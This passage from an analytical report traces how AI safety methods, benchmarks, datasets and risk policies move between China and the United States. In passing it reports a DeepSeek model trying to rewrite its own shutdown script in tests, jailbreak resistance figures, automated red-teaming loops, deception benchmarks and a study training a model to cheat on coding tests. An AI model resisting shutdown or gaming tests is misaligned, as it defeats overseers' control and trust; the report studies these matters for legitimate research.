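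The same Chinese paper contains a much clearer adaptation. OpenAI had used one model to read another's reasoning and report signs of deception. Ji and colleagues cite this work and change the method so that the model checks its own reasoning as it goes. They report that deceptive behaviour fell by 43.8% on average. Because one paper can contain both a documented modification and a case that is impossible to classify, a tracing project should record each method separately.

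It should also distinguish between tests that share a name. Another Chinese team published a different test called DeceptionBench in October 2025, and *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) cites both papers. A search for the name alone would not separate the influence of the two tests.

Interpretability research on moral ideas is harder to trace. Western researchers have discussed for years the kind of hidden misalignment that motivates *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, but this shared concern is weak evidence of borrowing. Tracing the paper's influences would require finding the sources of its measuring tools and its examples of moral judgments.

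SafeWork-R1 shows why a citation search should go back more than one step. Shanghai AI Lab measured how much information the model's internal states contained about a safe final answer, and found that the amount rose sharply at certain words, such as "Remember" and "Avoid". The laboratory cites a June 2025 paper by several of its own researchers for this technique. Someone who stopped at that paper would classify the method as Chinese. Reading the paper's references as well would show whether it cites foreign work for the technique.

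### How benchmarks change when they move

Researchers who borrow a safety test often keep the procedure and change the questions. A November 2025 report by CAICT, the research body under China's industry ministry, found that Chinese and foreign tests use similar techniques but differ in subject, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model follows domestic laws, policies and values.

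The difference is one of emphasis. CAICT itself tested 15 Chinese coding models for misuse and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. Shanghai AI Lab and two other Chinese institutions built PACEbench, a test of hacking ability, because they thought existing tests were too easy and artificial. They added networks with several machines, multi-step attacks and real defences, which made the test harder without adding political content.

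A researcher can measure how much a benchmark's content has changed by matching its categories to those in an earlier list and counting the questions in each. Reading the questions is also important, because the same label, such as "illegal activity", can cover different questions in each list. A question about organising a protest might count as illegal in one country and as ordinary politics in the other.

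Overall scores can hide these differences, for example if a Chinese benchmark had 600 questions on harms that also appear in Western lists and 400 on Chinese law and political values.

| | Safe answers on shared harms (of 600) | Safe answers on law and politics (of 400) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 570 | 200 | 77% |
| Model Y | 480 | 380 | 86% |

Model Y has the higher overall score, but an American who cares only about the shared harms would choose model X. A benchmark should therefore publish its results by category.

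The cause of a low score on a Chinese benchmark may be unclear. FLAMES is a Chinese-language benchmark that covers common harms and Chinese values such as harmony. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, only 38.1% of Claude Opus 4's answers were completely harmless by the FLAMES standard, and only 16.8% of those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Alibaba's Qwen model scored 39.1%, about the same as Claude, which suggests that a cultural gap is not the main cause. The questions are deliberately difficult, and that probably explains much of the result.

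### Dependence or parallel work

People can disagree about whether these cases show that Chinese alignment research depends on a Western agenda. Those who think they do can point out that Safe RLHF began with an American method, an American model and a problem that Anthropic had described. *R²AI* responds to a Western proposal, and DeceptionBench takes its central concepts from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and other Western researchers. On this view, Chinese researchers make real improvements while working on questions that others have decided are important.

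The opposing view is that researchers in both countries study the same questions because their models fail in the same ways. Any team that trains a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless will discover that the two goals can conflict. Using RLHF or LLaMA was also normal everywhere in 2023, so a Chinese team's use of them is weak evidence about China in particular. SafeWork-R1 partly supports this view, since its guiding idea, base model and main training algorithm are Chinese.

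To test whether Chinese research depends unusually heavily on American work, a researcher could compare alignment papers from China, Britain and Canada on the same topics and from the same year, recording where each paper's problem, method, model and data came from. If 70% of both the Chinese and the British papers took their problem from an American source, the result would reflect America's central position in the field. If the British figure were only 40%, the case for unusually heavy Chinese dependence would be stronger.

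The researcher would also measure the delay between papers by recording when the first American paper and the first Chinese paper on each new problem appeared. If Chinese researchers depend on American work, the Chinese paper should nearly always come later. If they work in parallel, the gaps should be short, and the Chinese paper should sometimes come first. The method works poorly for problems that American companies discuss privately before they publish, because Chinese researchers could then appear to be first when they were not.

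The cases here are too few to settle the argument, and they were chosen because they are well known. But they suggest that the answer differs for problems and solutions. Safe RLHF and *R²AI* both took up a problem that Western researchers had already defined, and both added something to the original solution.

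## Checking what Chinese AI companies apply to their models

Safe RLHF came from a university, so it shows what Chinese researchers can do with an American method but not how any Chinese company trains its chatbots. A company may use a method for years without publishing anything about it, or publish a paper on a method it never uses in a product. Checking whether safety research has reached Chinese products therefore requires examining the models and what their developers release with them.

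Technical reports, which companies publish with or after a new model, are the most detailed evidence, but the companies choose what to include. Safety policies set out what a company intends to do. Released code is mostly infrastructure for training. For example, Moonshot AI published the program that copies updated model parameters between its machines, which is unrelated to safety.

Outsiders can also test how a model behaves. They don't need the company's permission if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. But behaviour seldom reveals which method produced it. A model might refuse to help build a bomb because of RLHF, because its training included examples of refusals, or because a separate filter blocked the answer.

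### Methods in three technical reports

Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025), *GLM-5* (2026) from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Tsinghua, and DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describe how the companies trained their models after pre-training on text.

| Report | Methods | Where they came from | Safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2* | Training against automated attacks; the model ranks its own answers by written criteria; extra training on good examples (PTX loss) | No source cited for the first two; PTX loss from OpenAI | The chapter on evaluations includes a safety evaluation |
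| *GLM-5* | Worked examples, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general behaviour | Partly the company's own GLM-4.5 | The eight headline tests cover reasoning, coding and agent tasks |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO; the model judges answers by written criteria; distillation from specialist models | GRPO from DeepSeek; distillation from Chinese and American work | No safety section in the contents and no safety test in the evaluation setup |

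In its report, DeepSeek describes RLHF as the traditional approach for tasks whose answers are hard to check, but says it dropped the reward model that gives each answer a single score. Instead, the model being trained also judges the answers, reasoning about each one using written criteria, which requires far fewer human judgments. Anyone counting the Chinese companies that "use RLHF" would have to decide whether this method still qualifies.

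DeepSeek then combined more than ten specialist models into one by minimising this quantity:

sum over specialists of *w*ᵢ × KL(π, πᵢ)

Here π is the final model, πᵢ is a specialist and *w*ᵢ is the specialist's weight. DeepSeek uses the KL divergence to pull the final model towards the specialists, whereas RLHF uses it to keep a model close to its starting point. The report's examples of specialist subjects are mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions, and do not include safety.

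For this technique, DeepSeek cites a 2024 paper and a 2025 web post by Kevin Lu and the American company Thinking Machines Lab. The citation for the post reads "Lu and Lab", so a database could easily fail to connect it with an American company.

The Kimi K2 report says more about safety. Moonshot's staff wrote prompts about risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. One model turned these into harder attacks, for example by disguising them as role-play. A second model answered, and a third judged whether the attack had worked. American researchers had published a similar loop of attacker, target and judge in 2023. Moonshot's passage cites no source, so it is unclear where its method came from.

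The PTX loss is easier to trace because of its odd name, which comes from OpenAI's 2022 work on instruction-following models. OpenAI mixed ordinary pre-training text into reinforcement learning so that the model would not lose earlier abilities. Moonshot modified OpenAI's method by using hand-picked examples for the same purpose.

The abstract of *GLM-5* mentions "model alignment", but only to introduce a system that makes training more efficient.

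### How often companies publish safety results

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to the specific model for only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). For nine of those 31, or 1.1% of all the models reviewed, the result was available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The other 13 presumably had some disclosure but no result for the specific model.

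The count covers only what companies publish, and they may have run tests that they kept private. In September 2025, the Taiwanese technology news outlet DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, but gave no details of its scope or timing. Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore nonprofit AI Governance Exchange, said that American companies publish risk assessments partly to help raise money. DIGITIMES also cited experts who think Chinese companies keep quiet because the authorities are wary of AI risks and bad news could hurt market confidence.

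DeepSeek did publish a safety evaluation of its R1 model that September, in the journal *Nature*. Longterm Wiki's *DeepSeek Warns of Jailbreak Risks in Open-Source AI Models* describes it as the company's first. R1 had been publicly available since January, about eight months before the results appeared. Technical reports can also come out after a model's release. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement for a later model, promised a report with details of the evaluations.

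The 3.6% figure also depends on what is counted. If a company releases its only model family in eight sizes and publishes a safety test of just the largest, it has results for one-eighth of its releases but all of its model families. Weighting by number of users would give a third answer, since most people use a few popular models. The figure also combines almost six years, so it can't show whether disclosure has improved.

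The 3.6% would be easier to interpret alongside an American figure calculated by the same rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records which tests each company discloses, what methods it used and whether it tested the version it released. This helps compare companies, but it doesn't give the percentage of their releases with published results. American companies also release many small models and minor updates, so their percentage could be well below 100 even if they test every flagship model.

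American practice is an imperfect standard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that even the best-performing companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight.

### Borrowed rules for managing risk

Chinese companies have also taken up foreign ideas about managing dangerous models. In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that these voluntary commitments were meant to make companies identify red lines, or capabilities that would be too dangerous, and plan what to do if a model crossed one. Zhipu AI was among the companies that signed.

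Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a set of domestic commitments in December 2024. AI Frontiers found that these closely mirrored the commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit. CnAISDA presented a slightly expanded version in July 2025, but DeepSeek was absent from that round.

According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by 2025, and compliance elsewhere was patchy. The similar wording is therefore good evidence that the ideas reached China, but it only weakly supports the claim that companies changed how they build models.

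Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI went further in July 2025 with their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of the most capable models. They also published an evaluation that applied it to Chinese and foreign models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that both the risks they studied and their methods had moved closer to American and British practice. Shanghai AI Lab ran its tests with Inspect, software from the British government's AI institute, which is clear evidence of borrowing from Britain, though not from the United States.

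The framework has since influenced a company. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that refers to red lines from the framework's second version, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones:

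| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis of red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The same committee's approval, and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

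DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as security, legal and product, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek may also invite outside experts.

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other developers have released. If a competitor publishes a more dangerous open-weight model, DeepSeek's next model could move from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. Anthropic's policy instead ties safeguards to what a model can do. DeepSeek appears to have adapted Western companies' general approach, though its policy refers to a Chinese framework.

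It is too early to know whether the policy will change DeepSeek's releases. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that AI companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek will keep written records for L3 models internally and has not committed to publishing its full analyses. But it requires future model cards, the short documents that accompany a release, to list the risks it evaluated and explain the decision to publish, so anyone can check whether the next release has such a card.

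### The state's role in setting standards

A low rate of company disclosure may partly reflect a difference in who sets safety standards. One can reasonably argue that in China this is the government's job, and that a company that meets the government's standards has less reason to publish its own policy or test results.

Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek are among the drafters of a Chinese generative AI safety standard, alongside government bodies and universities, according to CSET's translation. The state research body CAICT invited companies to submit models for testing in June and July 2026 and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes another state-led testing effort, which covers problems such as data leaks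 and false statements.

Missing company documents therefore don't prove that nobody tests Chinese models. Anyone repeating the SemiAnalysis count should decide in advance whether a state certificate qualifies as a published result, and report the total with and without certificates.

However, state testing doesn't fully replace company disclosure. A test for illegal content or data leaks may reveal little about whether a model would help with a biological weapon or resist being shut down. Certificates also usually don't describe how a company trained its model, so they are of little help in tracing how methods pass between countries.

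### Training on American models' answers

Safety behaviour could also reach Chinese models without anyone reading or citing a safety paper. In distillation, developers train one model on the answers of another. If the answers include refusals of dangerous requests, the new model may learn to refuse as well.

A Chinese model can learn from American models without its developer intending it. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that some web pages in its training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, which could have passed on knowledge indirectly. DeepSeek denied intentionally adding such answers during the cooldown phase of pre-training.

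Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, alleged that Moonshot secretly distilled Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, according to the news site Forkast. Anthropic had earlier complained of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Moonshot did not respond to Forkast's questions about the allegations.

Even if the accusations are true, they don't establish that safety behaviour was copied. People who want to copy a model's coding ability will mostly ask it for code. If one in 1,000 of their questions produced a refusal, a million exchanges would contain only 1,000 refusals, and the developers could delete those before training. Also, some American safeguards are separate filters around the model, which another model can't learn simply by imitating ordinary answers.

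SafeWork-R1 is a better-documented case, because Shanghai AI Lab disclosed that American models helped produce its training data. But people labelled some of that data, and the lab added much else, so the result doesn't show how much safety behaviour would transfer through imitation alone.

An experiment could measure this directly. Researchers would train two copies of the same base model on an American model's answers, removing the refusals for one of them. They would then give the same dangerous requests to both copies and to a third copy without this training. If the copy trained with refusals refused more often than the one trained without them, the refusals would have passed on safety behaviour. If the copy trained without refusals also refused more often than the third copy, ordinary answers would have passed on some of that behaviour.

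Looking for familiar phrases in a finished model is much less reliable. A Chinese model that refuses in the same words as ChatGPT may have learned them from the many ChatGPT answers people have posted online.

### Why weak safeguards don't show ignorance

In July 2026, the British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for hacking ability in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Forkast reported that the model's safeguards failed to stop it from carrying out offensive cyber operations. Other tests show why this failure isn't proof that Moonshot didn't know how to prevent it.

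Holistic AI, a testing company, measured how often models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* gives the results:

| Model | Developer | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 97% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Exp | DeepSeek | 87% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | Alibaba | 84% |
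| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 32% |

The two Alibaba models are 52 percentage points apart. Alibaba released both in 2025, years after the main alignment methods became public, so lack of access to those methods probably doesn't explain the gap. Kimi K2 is an even clearer case, because Moonshot's technical report had already described training the model against automated jailbreaks, yet the updated version that Holistic AI tested resisted fewer than half of them.

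A company can know a method and still get weak results. It may have trained on too few attacks, used most of its computing power for coding and reasoning, or accepted more harmful answers to avoid refusing harmless requests. It may also rely on filters that outsiders don't test.

In Concordia AI's tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, ChinaTechNews reports. Downloaded weights don't include the filters, so a tester who used only the weights would have recorded the higher rate. For this reason, DeepSeek's new policy requires tests without filters before an open-weight release, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

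Comparisons between companies are fairer when every model takes the same test. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a model family unrelated to Kimi K2, compares its own models with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same 88 sets of English safety tasks, with a single OpenAI model grading all the answers. Separate tests of AI agents covered direct malicious requests and instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Testing only in English could still miss safeguards that work better in Chinese.

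Even a fair test can only compare how safe the models are. To argue that a company didn't know a method, an investigator would need evidence from its development process, such as internal records of engineers struggling with a problem that a published paper had already solved.

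## Measuring American use of Chinese safety research

American papers cite Chinese research much less than Chinese papers cite American research, but citations capture only part of what Americans use. American safety researchers also train models on Chinese datasets, apply Chinese algorithms, run experiments on Chinese open-weight models and read about Chinese work in English. Each kind of use leaves a different record, and much of this use involves Chinese AI research unrelated to safety.

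### Downloads of two Peking University datasets

The datasets BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF are the easiest Chinese safety exports to trace, because anyone can download them and papers usually name the data they train on. *BeaverTails* reports safety labels for 333,963 question-answer pairs, along with 361,903 comparisons between answers. *PKU-SafeRLHF* reports 166,800 human preferences. Both datasets have separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, as the Safe RLHF method requires.

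Much of the material in BeaverTails is American. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) points out that the Peking University team built it from a dataset that Anthropic had released, and *Representation Noising* (2024) says the team used Alpaca-7B, Stanford's version of a Meta model, to write harmful answers. The team contributed the labels and the scheme behind them.

Hugging Face, an American site that hosts datasets and models, normally shows how often people downloaded a dataset in the past month. Saved copies of its pages give these figures for PKU-SafeRLHF:

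| Date of the copy | Monthly downloads | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 10,100 | 71 |
| About July 2024 | 166,000 | 95 |
| March 2026 | 6,570 | 171 |

Downloads of PKU-SafeRLHF rose sixteenfold in about two months and later fell by 96%, while likes, which accumulate over time, kept growing. Researchers' interest probably did not change that sharply. A more likely cause is software that downloads the data again every time it runs. For example, Promptfoo's *BeaverTails Dataset for LLM Safety Testing* describes a tool that automatically fetches test questions from BeaverTails. One team running such a program on many machines could produce thousands of downloads, compared with one for a laboratory that saves the files and uses them for years.

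The download figures also don't show which countries the users are in. They show that people outside the Peking University team could easily get the data, but evidence of American use has to come from papers.

### American companies that used the data

Microsoft used BeaverTails to train several Phi models, which are small open-weight language models. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) says that safety training drew on two outside preference datasets, which it cites as "BJN+22" and "JLD+23". The reference list in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) identifies the second as BeaverTails. The same two codes appear in the safety section of the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025). Searching only those safety sections for "BeaverTails" would miss Microsoft's use of it.

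The reports don't show how much of the Phi models' behaviour came from BeaverTails, because Microsoft modified the outside data and added its own. Microsoft may since have stopped using BeaverTails, which is not among the four public datasets that the *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) names for safety training. However, that model handles images as well as text, so it needed different data.

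*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter from Roblox, an American gaming company, that checks users' prompts and a chatbot's answers for harmful content. Of the filter's 384,233 training examples, 99,481 (26%) came from BeaverTails, more than from either of the other two public datasets.

The share of training examples is a poor measure of how much BeaverTails helped. When Roblox trained a version on only the three public datasets, it had an F1 score of 20.3% on the company's own test, compared with 79.6% for the full version. The test covers behavior that general safety datasets largely ignore, such as asking for donations or directing others to different platforms. To measure how much BeaverTails contributed, Roblox would have had to train another version without it.

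IBM used BeaverTails to test its safety filter. *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports that the larger version of the filter scored 0.895, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen harmful answer as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one 89.5% of the time. Testing on a dataset is a weaker form of adoption than training on it, because the finished product contains nothing from the data, but IBM still measured its filter partly against Chinese judgments about which answers are harmful.

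Some researchers have used more than the data. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) trained models on BeaverTails and scored their answers with the Peking University group's reward and cost models. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes converting the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails to a new format. A count of uses should record the training data, labels, harm categories and scoring models separately, since a paper can use some without the others.

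*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that the two datasets overlap substantially, so a paper that uses both should not count as two independent cases of influence. It also found only 16,140 different prompts in the 290,948 rows of BeaverTails it examined, or about 18 rows per prompt. Models trained on pairs from BeaverTails judged about 63% of similar pairs correctly, compared with about 89% for a smaller dataset cleaned for the study. Some of BeaverTails' popularity may therefore come from its size and early release rather than its quality.

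### GRPO and a Microsoft study of AI agents

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a Chinese training algorithm that has become common in American AI research, including work on safety. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about mathematical reasoning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes GRPO as inspired by PPO, an earlier algorithm from OpenAI.

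PPO trains a second model, called a critic, to estimate how well an answer will score. The critic is usually as large as the model in training, so it needs a lot of memory. GRPO replaces it with a comparison. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, each answer receives a reward, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula:

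advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four answers receive rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. The advantages are then 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely.

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO at Microsoft Research to make AI agents safer. The agents plan a step, can check whether it is safe, and then act or refuse. The researchers had no correct answers to train on, so they used another model to judge the agents' attempts.

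Agarwal and colleagues had the judge compare the four attempts at each task in pairs, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The simplest judge would instead mark each attempt as appropriate or inappropriate, but if all four received the same mark, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from that task. With pairwise comparison, an attempt that beats the other three scores 3, even if all four are acceptable. For one of the models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, training cut the harm score on a test of malicious requests from 0.18 to 0.09. The benefits varied by model. Microsoft's Phi-4, which was already cautious, became more useful but somewhat less safe.

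An analyst who assigns papers to countries by location could easily leave this study out of the American total, because the study lists its researchers' affiliation only as "Microsoft Research", which has laboratories in India and China as well as the United States.

Microsoft's use of GRPO shows that Chinese AI research helps Americans do safety research, but DeepSeek did not develop GRPO to make AI safer. Counting citations of *DeepSeekMath* in safety papers as American use of Chinese safety research would therefore produce a figure that is much too high.

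GRPO, a Chinese training method, can also spread without a Chinese model. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used it to train Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to cheat on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, in order to study what else changed in the model's behaviour. A search for papers that experiment on Qwen or DeepSeek would miss this use of GRPO.

### Chinese models in scientific papers

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, August 2026) shows how widely scientists use Chinese open-weight models, though it covers all of science, not just AI safety. Dunivin searched about 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models, then used trained classifiers to exclude papers that only mentioned a model or used one only for help with writing. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a model in the research itself.

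Dunivin analysed papers that used a single family of models separately from those that used several. Researchers who compare models usually include a Chinese one for completeness, so a paper that relies on one family is better evidence of what its authors prefer. Dunivin sorted 48,129 single-family papers by the first and last authors' links to China. The table gives the estimated chance that a paper in each group used a Chinese open-weight model, adjusted for research field.

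| Link to China | Share of papers | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the two authors at a Chinese institution | 28.9% | 2.2% | 37.1% |
| No known Chinese institution, but at least one Chinese name | 11.5% | 0.6% | 15.4% |
| No observed link | 59.6% | 0.3% | 9.2% |

Papers with no observed link to China were about 30 times as likely to use Chinese models in 2026 as in 2023. They were still twice as likely to use an open-weight model from elsewhere (18.5%) as a Chinese one. Among papers that used several model families, Qwen had almost caught up with OpenAI's GPT models by 2026, with 62.1% using Qwen and 64.6% using GPT.

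The group with no observed link also includes researchers in Europe, India and everywhere else outside China, so the 9.2% is not a figure for Americans alone. The group with Chinese names is also hard to interpret, because a person's name is weak evidence of their professional contacts.

Missing affiliations are a bigger problem. Only 39.5% of the single-family papers that used Qwen in 2026 had a known country for either author. Open-weight models appeared in 44.0% of all single-family papers that year but in 35.8% of those in the sample. The table therefore probably understates the rate of Chinese model use in at least one group, but the data can't show which.

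A researcher could adapt the study to safety by keeping only papers that a classifier identifies as safety research and replacing the three groups with authors' countries. Dunivin has published the code. The researcher would have to look up the missing affiliations by hand, at least for a sample.

### Why safety researchers choose Chinese models

The reasons are mostly practical. Agarwal and colleagues wanted open-weight models of different families and sizes, and three of the four they trained were versions of Qwen. They could not retrain OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5, so they could only add instructions and a tool for refusing.

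Qwen comes in many sizes, which helps researchers test whether a safety method still works on larger models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* compared three sizes of Qwen3 and found that its method's advantage increased with size.

Roblox used Chinese models as tools for building its filter. A small DeepSeek model wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Three other models answered them, including a Qwen model modified to remove its tendency to refuse. Nandwana and colleagues used several models to make the answers more varied and realistic. DeepSeek-R1 helped label the results and wrote explanations for about two-thirds of all training examples. Removing the explanations lowered the filter's score on some tests and raised it on others, including Roblox's own.

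American government testers, by contrast, studied Kimi K3 because it might help people carry out cyberattacks. Their work depended on access to a Chinese model but did not apply Chinese safety research.

One way to separate the two is to ask whether the study would still make sense with a different model. If Agarwal and colleagues had used Llama instead of Qwen, their numbers would have changed but their method would not. Learning from Chinese safety research means taking a safety idea, dataset, test or finding from it. The Microsoft study happens to contain both kinds of use:

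| Chinese contribution | What Microsoft used it for | Safety research? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen models from Alibaba | Training and testing the agents | No |
| GRPO from DeepSeek | Updating the models | No |
| The verl software library from ByteDance | Running the training | No |
| Agent-SafetyBench from Tsinghua | About 2,000 training tasks | Yes |

A citation database would record all four as American citations of Chinese work, but only the citation of Agent-SafetyBench is evidence that Chinese safety research reached Microsoft, although Agarwal and colleagues used its tasks without their safety labels.

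Safety knowledge can also pass from the United States to China when Americans use a Chinese model in their research. If they publish a way to make Qwen refuse dangerous requests, Alibaba can apply it more easily than a company whose models they didn't test.

### Reading Chinese work in English

Several newsletters and translation projects summarise Chinese AI research and policy for English readers. They differ considerably in how much technical safety research they cover.

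Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, which started in 2018, is among the oldest. Issue 261 covered CAICT's launch of a safety benchmark in April 2024, and issue 351 came out almost two years later, so Ding produces nearly one issue a week. Readers vote on what to translate, so safety work appears when they ask for it.

Issue 351 of ChinAI, for example, reported that CAICT had rated two of the 15 coding models it tested as high risk and nine as medium risk. It also reported that Peking University researchers had found that a short phrase about paths in a tree could make DeepSeek-R1 reason endlessly. An American working on the reliability of reasoning models could use that finding without knowing Chinese.

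Ding also corrected a mistake in the same issue. The previous summer, he had missed CAICT's tests of coding models and so concluded that its benchmark was shrinking. If a specialist who reads Chinese can overlook a major set of safety tests for months, people who rely on summaries will miss more.

Two other newsletters focus on AI safety and governance. Concordia AI has published AI Safety in China since 2023, covering technical papers as well as policy. The China AI Bulletin comes out every two weeks and covers five subjects, one of which is Chinese safety papers. Its publisher, the Safe AI Forum, is an American nonprofit that promotes international cooperation on extreme AI risks.

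CSET and Stanford's DigiChina mainly translate or analyse government documents. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) lists 29 selections from Chinese-language sources for May to July 2026. Four are CSET translations, including one of a draft regulation on ethics reviews for AI. None of the 29 is a technical safety paper. These sources are more useful for learning how China governs AI than for following its alignment research.

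Newsletter audience figures would be of limited help in measuring American use of Chinese safety research. The China AI Bulletin's introduction and issue 351 of ChinAI give no readership numbers, and a subscriber total would combine safety researchers with officials, journalists and investors. It would also leave out Americans who read Chinese papers directly, many of which are in English.

Tracking American citations of a paper after a newsletter mentions it would be more informative. A researcher could take 50 Chinese safety papers that a newsletter summarised and match each with a similar paper that it did not mention. If the summarised papers later received more American citations, the newsletter might be the reason. Editors tend to pick papers that would have attracted attention anyway, so the papers in each pair should have similar citation counts from before the newsletter came out.

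### Whether the exchange runs only one way

The datasets are the strongest evidence against the claim that safety research passes almost entirely from the United States to China. Microsoft and Roblox trained safety systems on BeaverTails, a dataset that Chinese researchers made specifically for safety, and IBM tested a safety system on it.

GRPO and Qwen are much weaker evidence, even though Americans use them more widely. They show that American safety researchers depend on Chinese technology, but those researchers could still be learning little from Chinese safety research. The newsletters show that information is available, but not that safety researchers change their work after reading it.

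The claim is more plausible for ideas than for data. Microsoft, Roblox and IBM used Chinese data to work on problems Americans were already studying. An American team taking up a problem because a Chinese paper had defined it would be better evidence of intellectual influence.

A few known cases can disprove the claim that Americans use no Chinese safety research, but they can't show how unequal the exchange is. To measure that, a researcher could sample 200 recent safety papers from each country and count how many use a safety dataset from the other for training or testing. If 20 of the American papers used a Chinese dataset and 120 of the Chinese papers used an American one, Chinese papers would be six times as likely to use the other country's data, but one in ten American papers would still depend on Chinese safety work. The researcher should also count each country's available datasets,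 since Americans may use fewer Chinese datasets only because there are fewer to use.

Datasets with mixed origins need their own category. When Roblox trained on BeaverTails, it used Peking University's labels on answers to questions from Anthropic. Counting this only as a Chinese export would ignore the American contribution, but leaving it out would mean Peking University's work isn't counted at all.

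## Counting who meets at conferences and dialogues

Roblox could train its filter on BeaverTails without meeting the Peking University team, whereas conferences and expert dialogues give researchers a chance to talk. But saying that American and Chinese safety researchers "meet" at a conference can mean any of three things, and each needs its own count.

| What "meeting" means | What to count | What the count misses |
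|---|---|---|
| Papers in the same proceedings | Accepted papers, by the authors' countries | Whether the authors travelled |
| People in the same room | Participants, by country and site | Who talked to whom |
| Work done together afterwards | New joint papers or projects by people who had not worked together before | Advice and informal help |

### Papers in the same proceedings

The three leading machine-learning conferences are NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) has a similar role in language research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covers 69,344 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences, including these four. *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026) gives the NeurIPS total for 2026, and ICLR (2026) and ICML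 (2026) published their own totals for that year.

| Main-track papers accepted | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 1,898 | 5,286 | 7,896 |
| ICML | 1,084 | 3,330 | 6,552 |
| ICLR | 687 | 3,703 | 5,357 |
| ACL | 778 | 1,698 | — |

Sokolov and Kogan put ICML's 2026 total at 6,352, exactly 200 lower, which may be a typing error in one of the two sources.

Silva used language models to classify the papers from their titles and abstracts. A paper counted as safety research if its main focus was aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Work on the robustness of narrower systems went into a separate class. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% (about 35 papers) in 2020 to 6.4% (about 1,290) in 2025. More than half of the 2,182 safety papers from those six years appeared in 2025.

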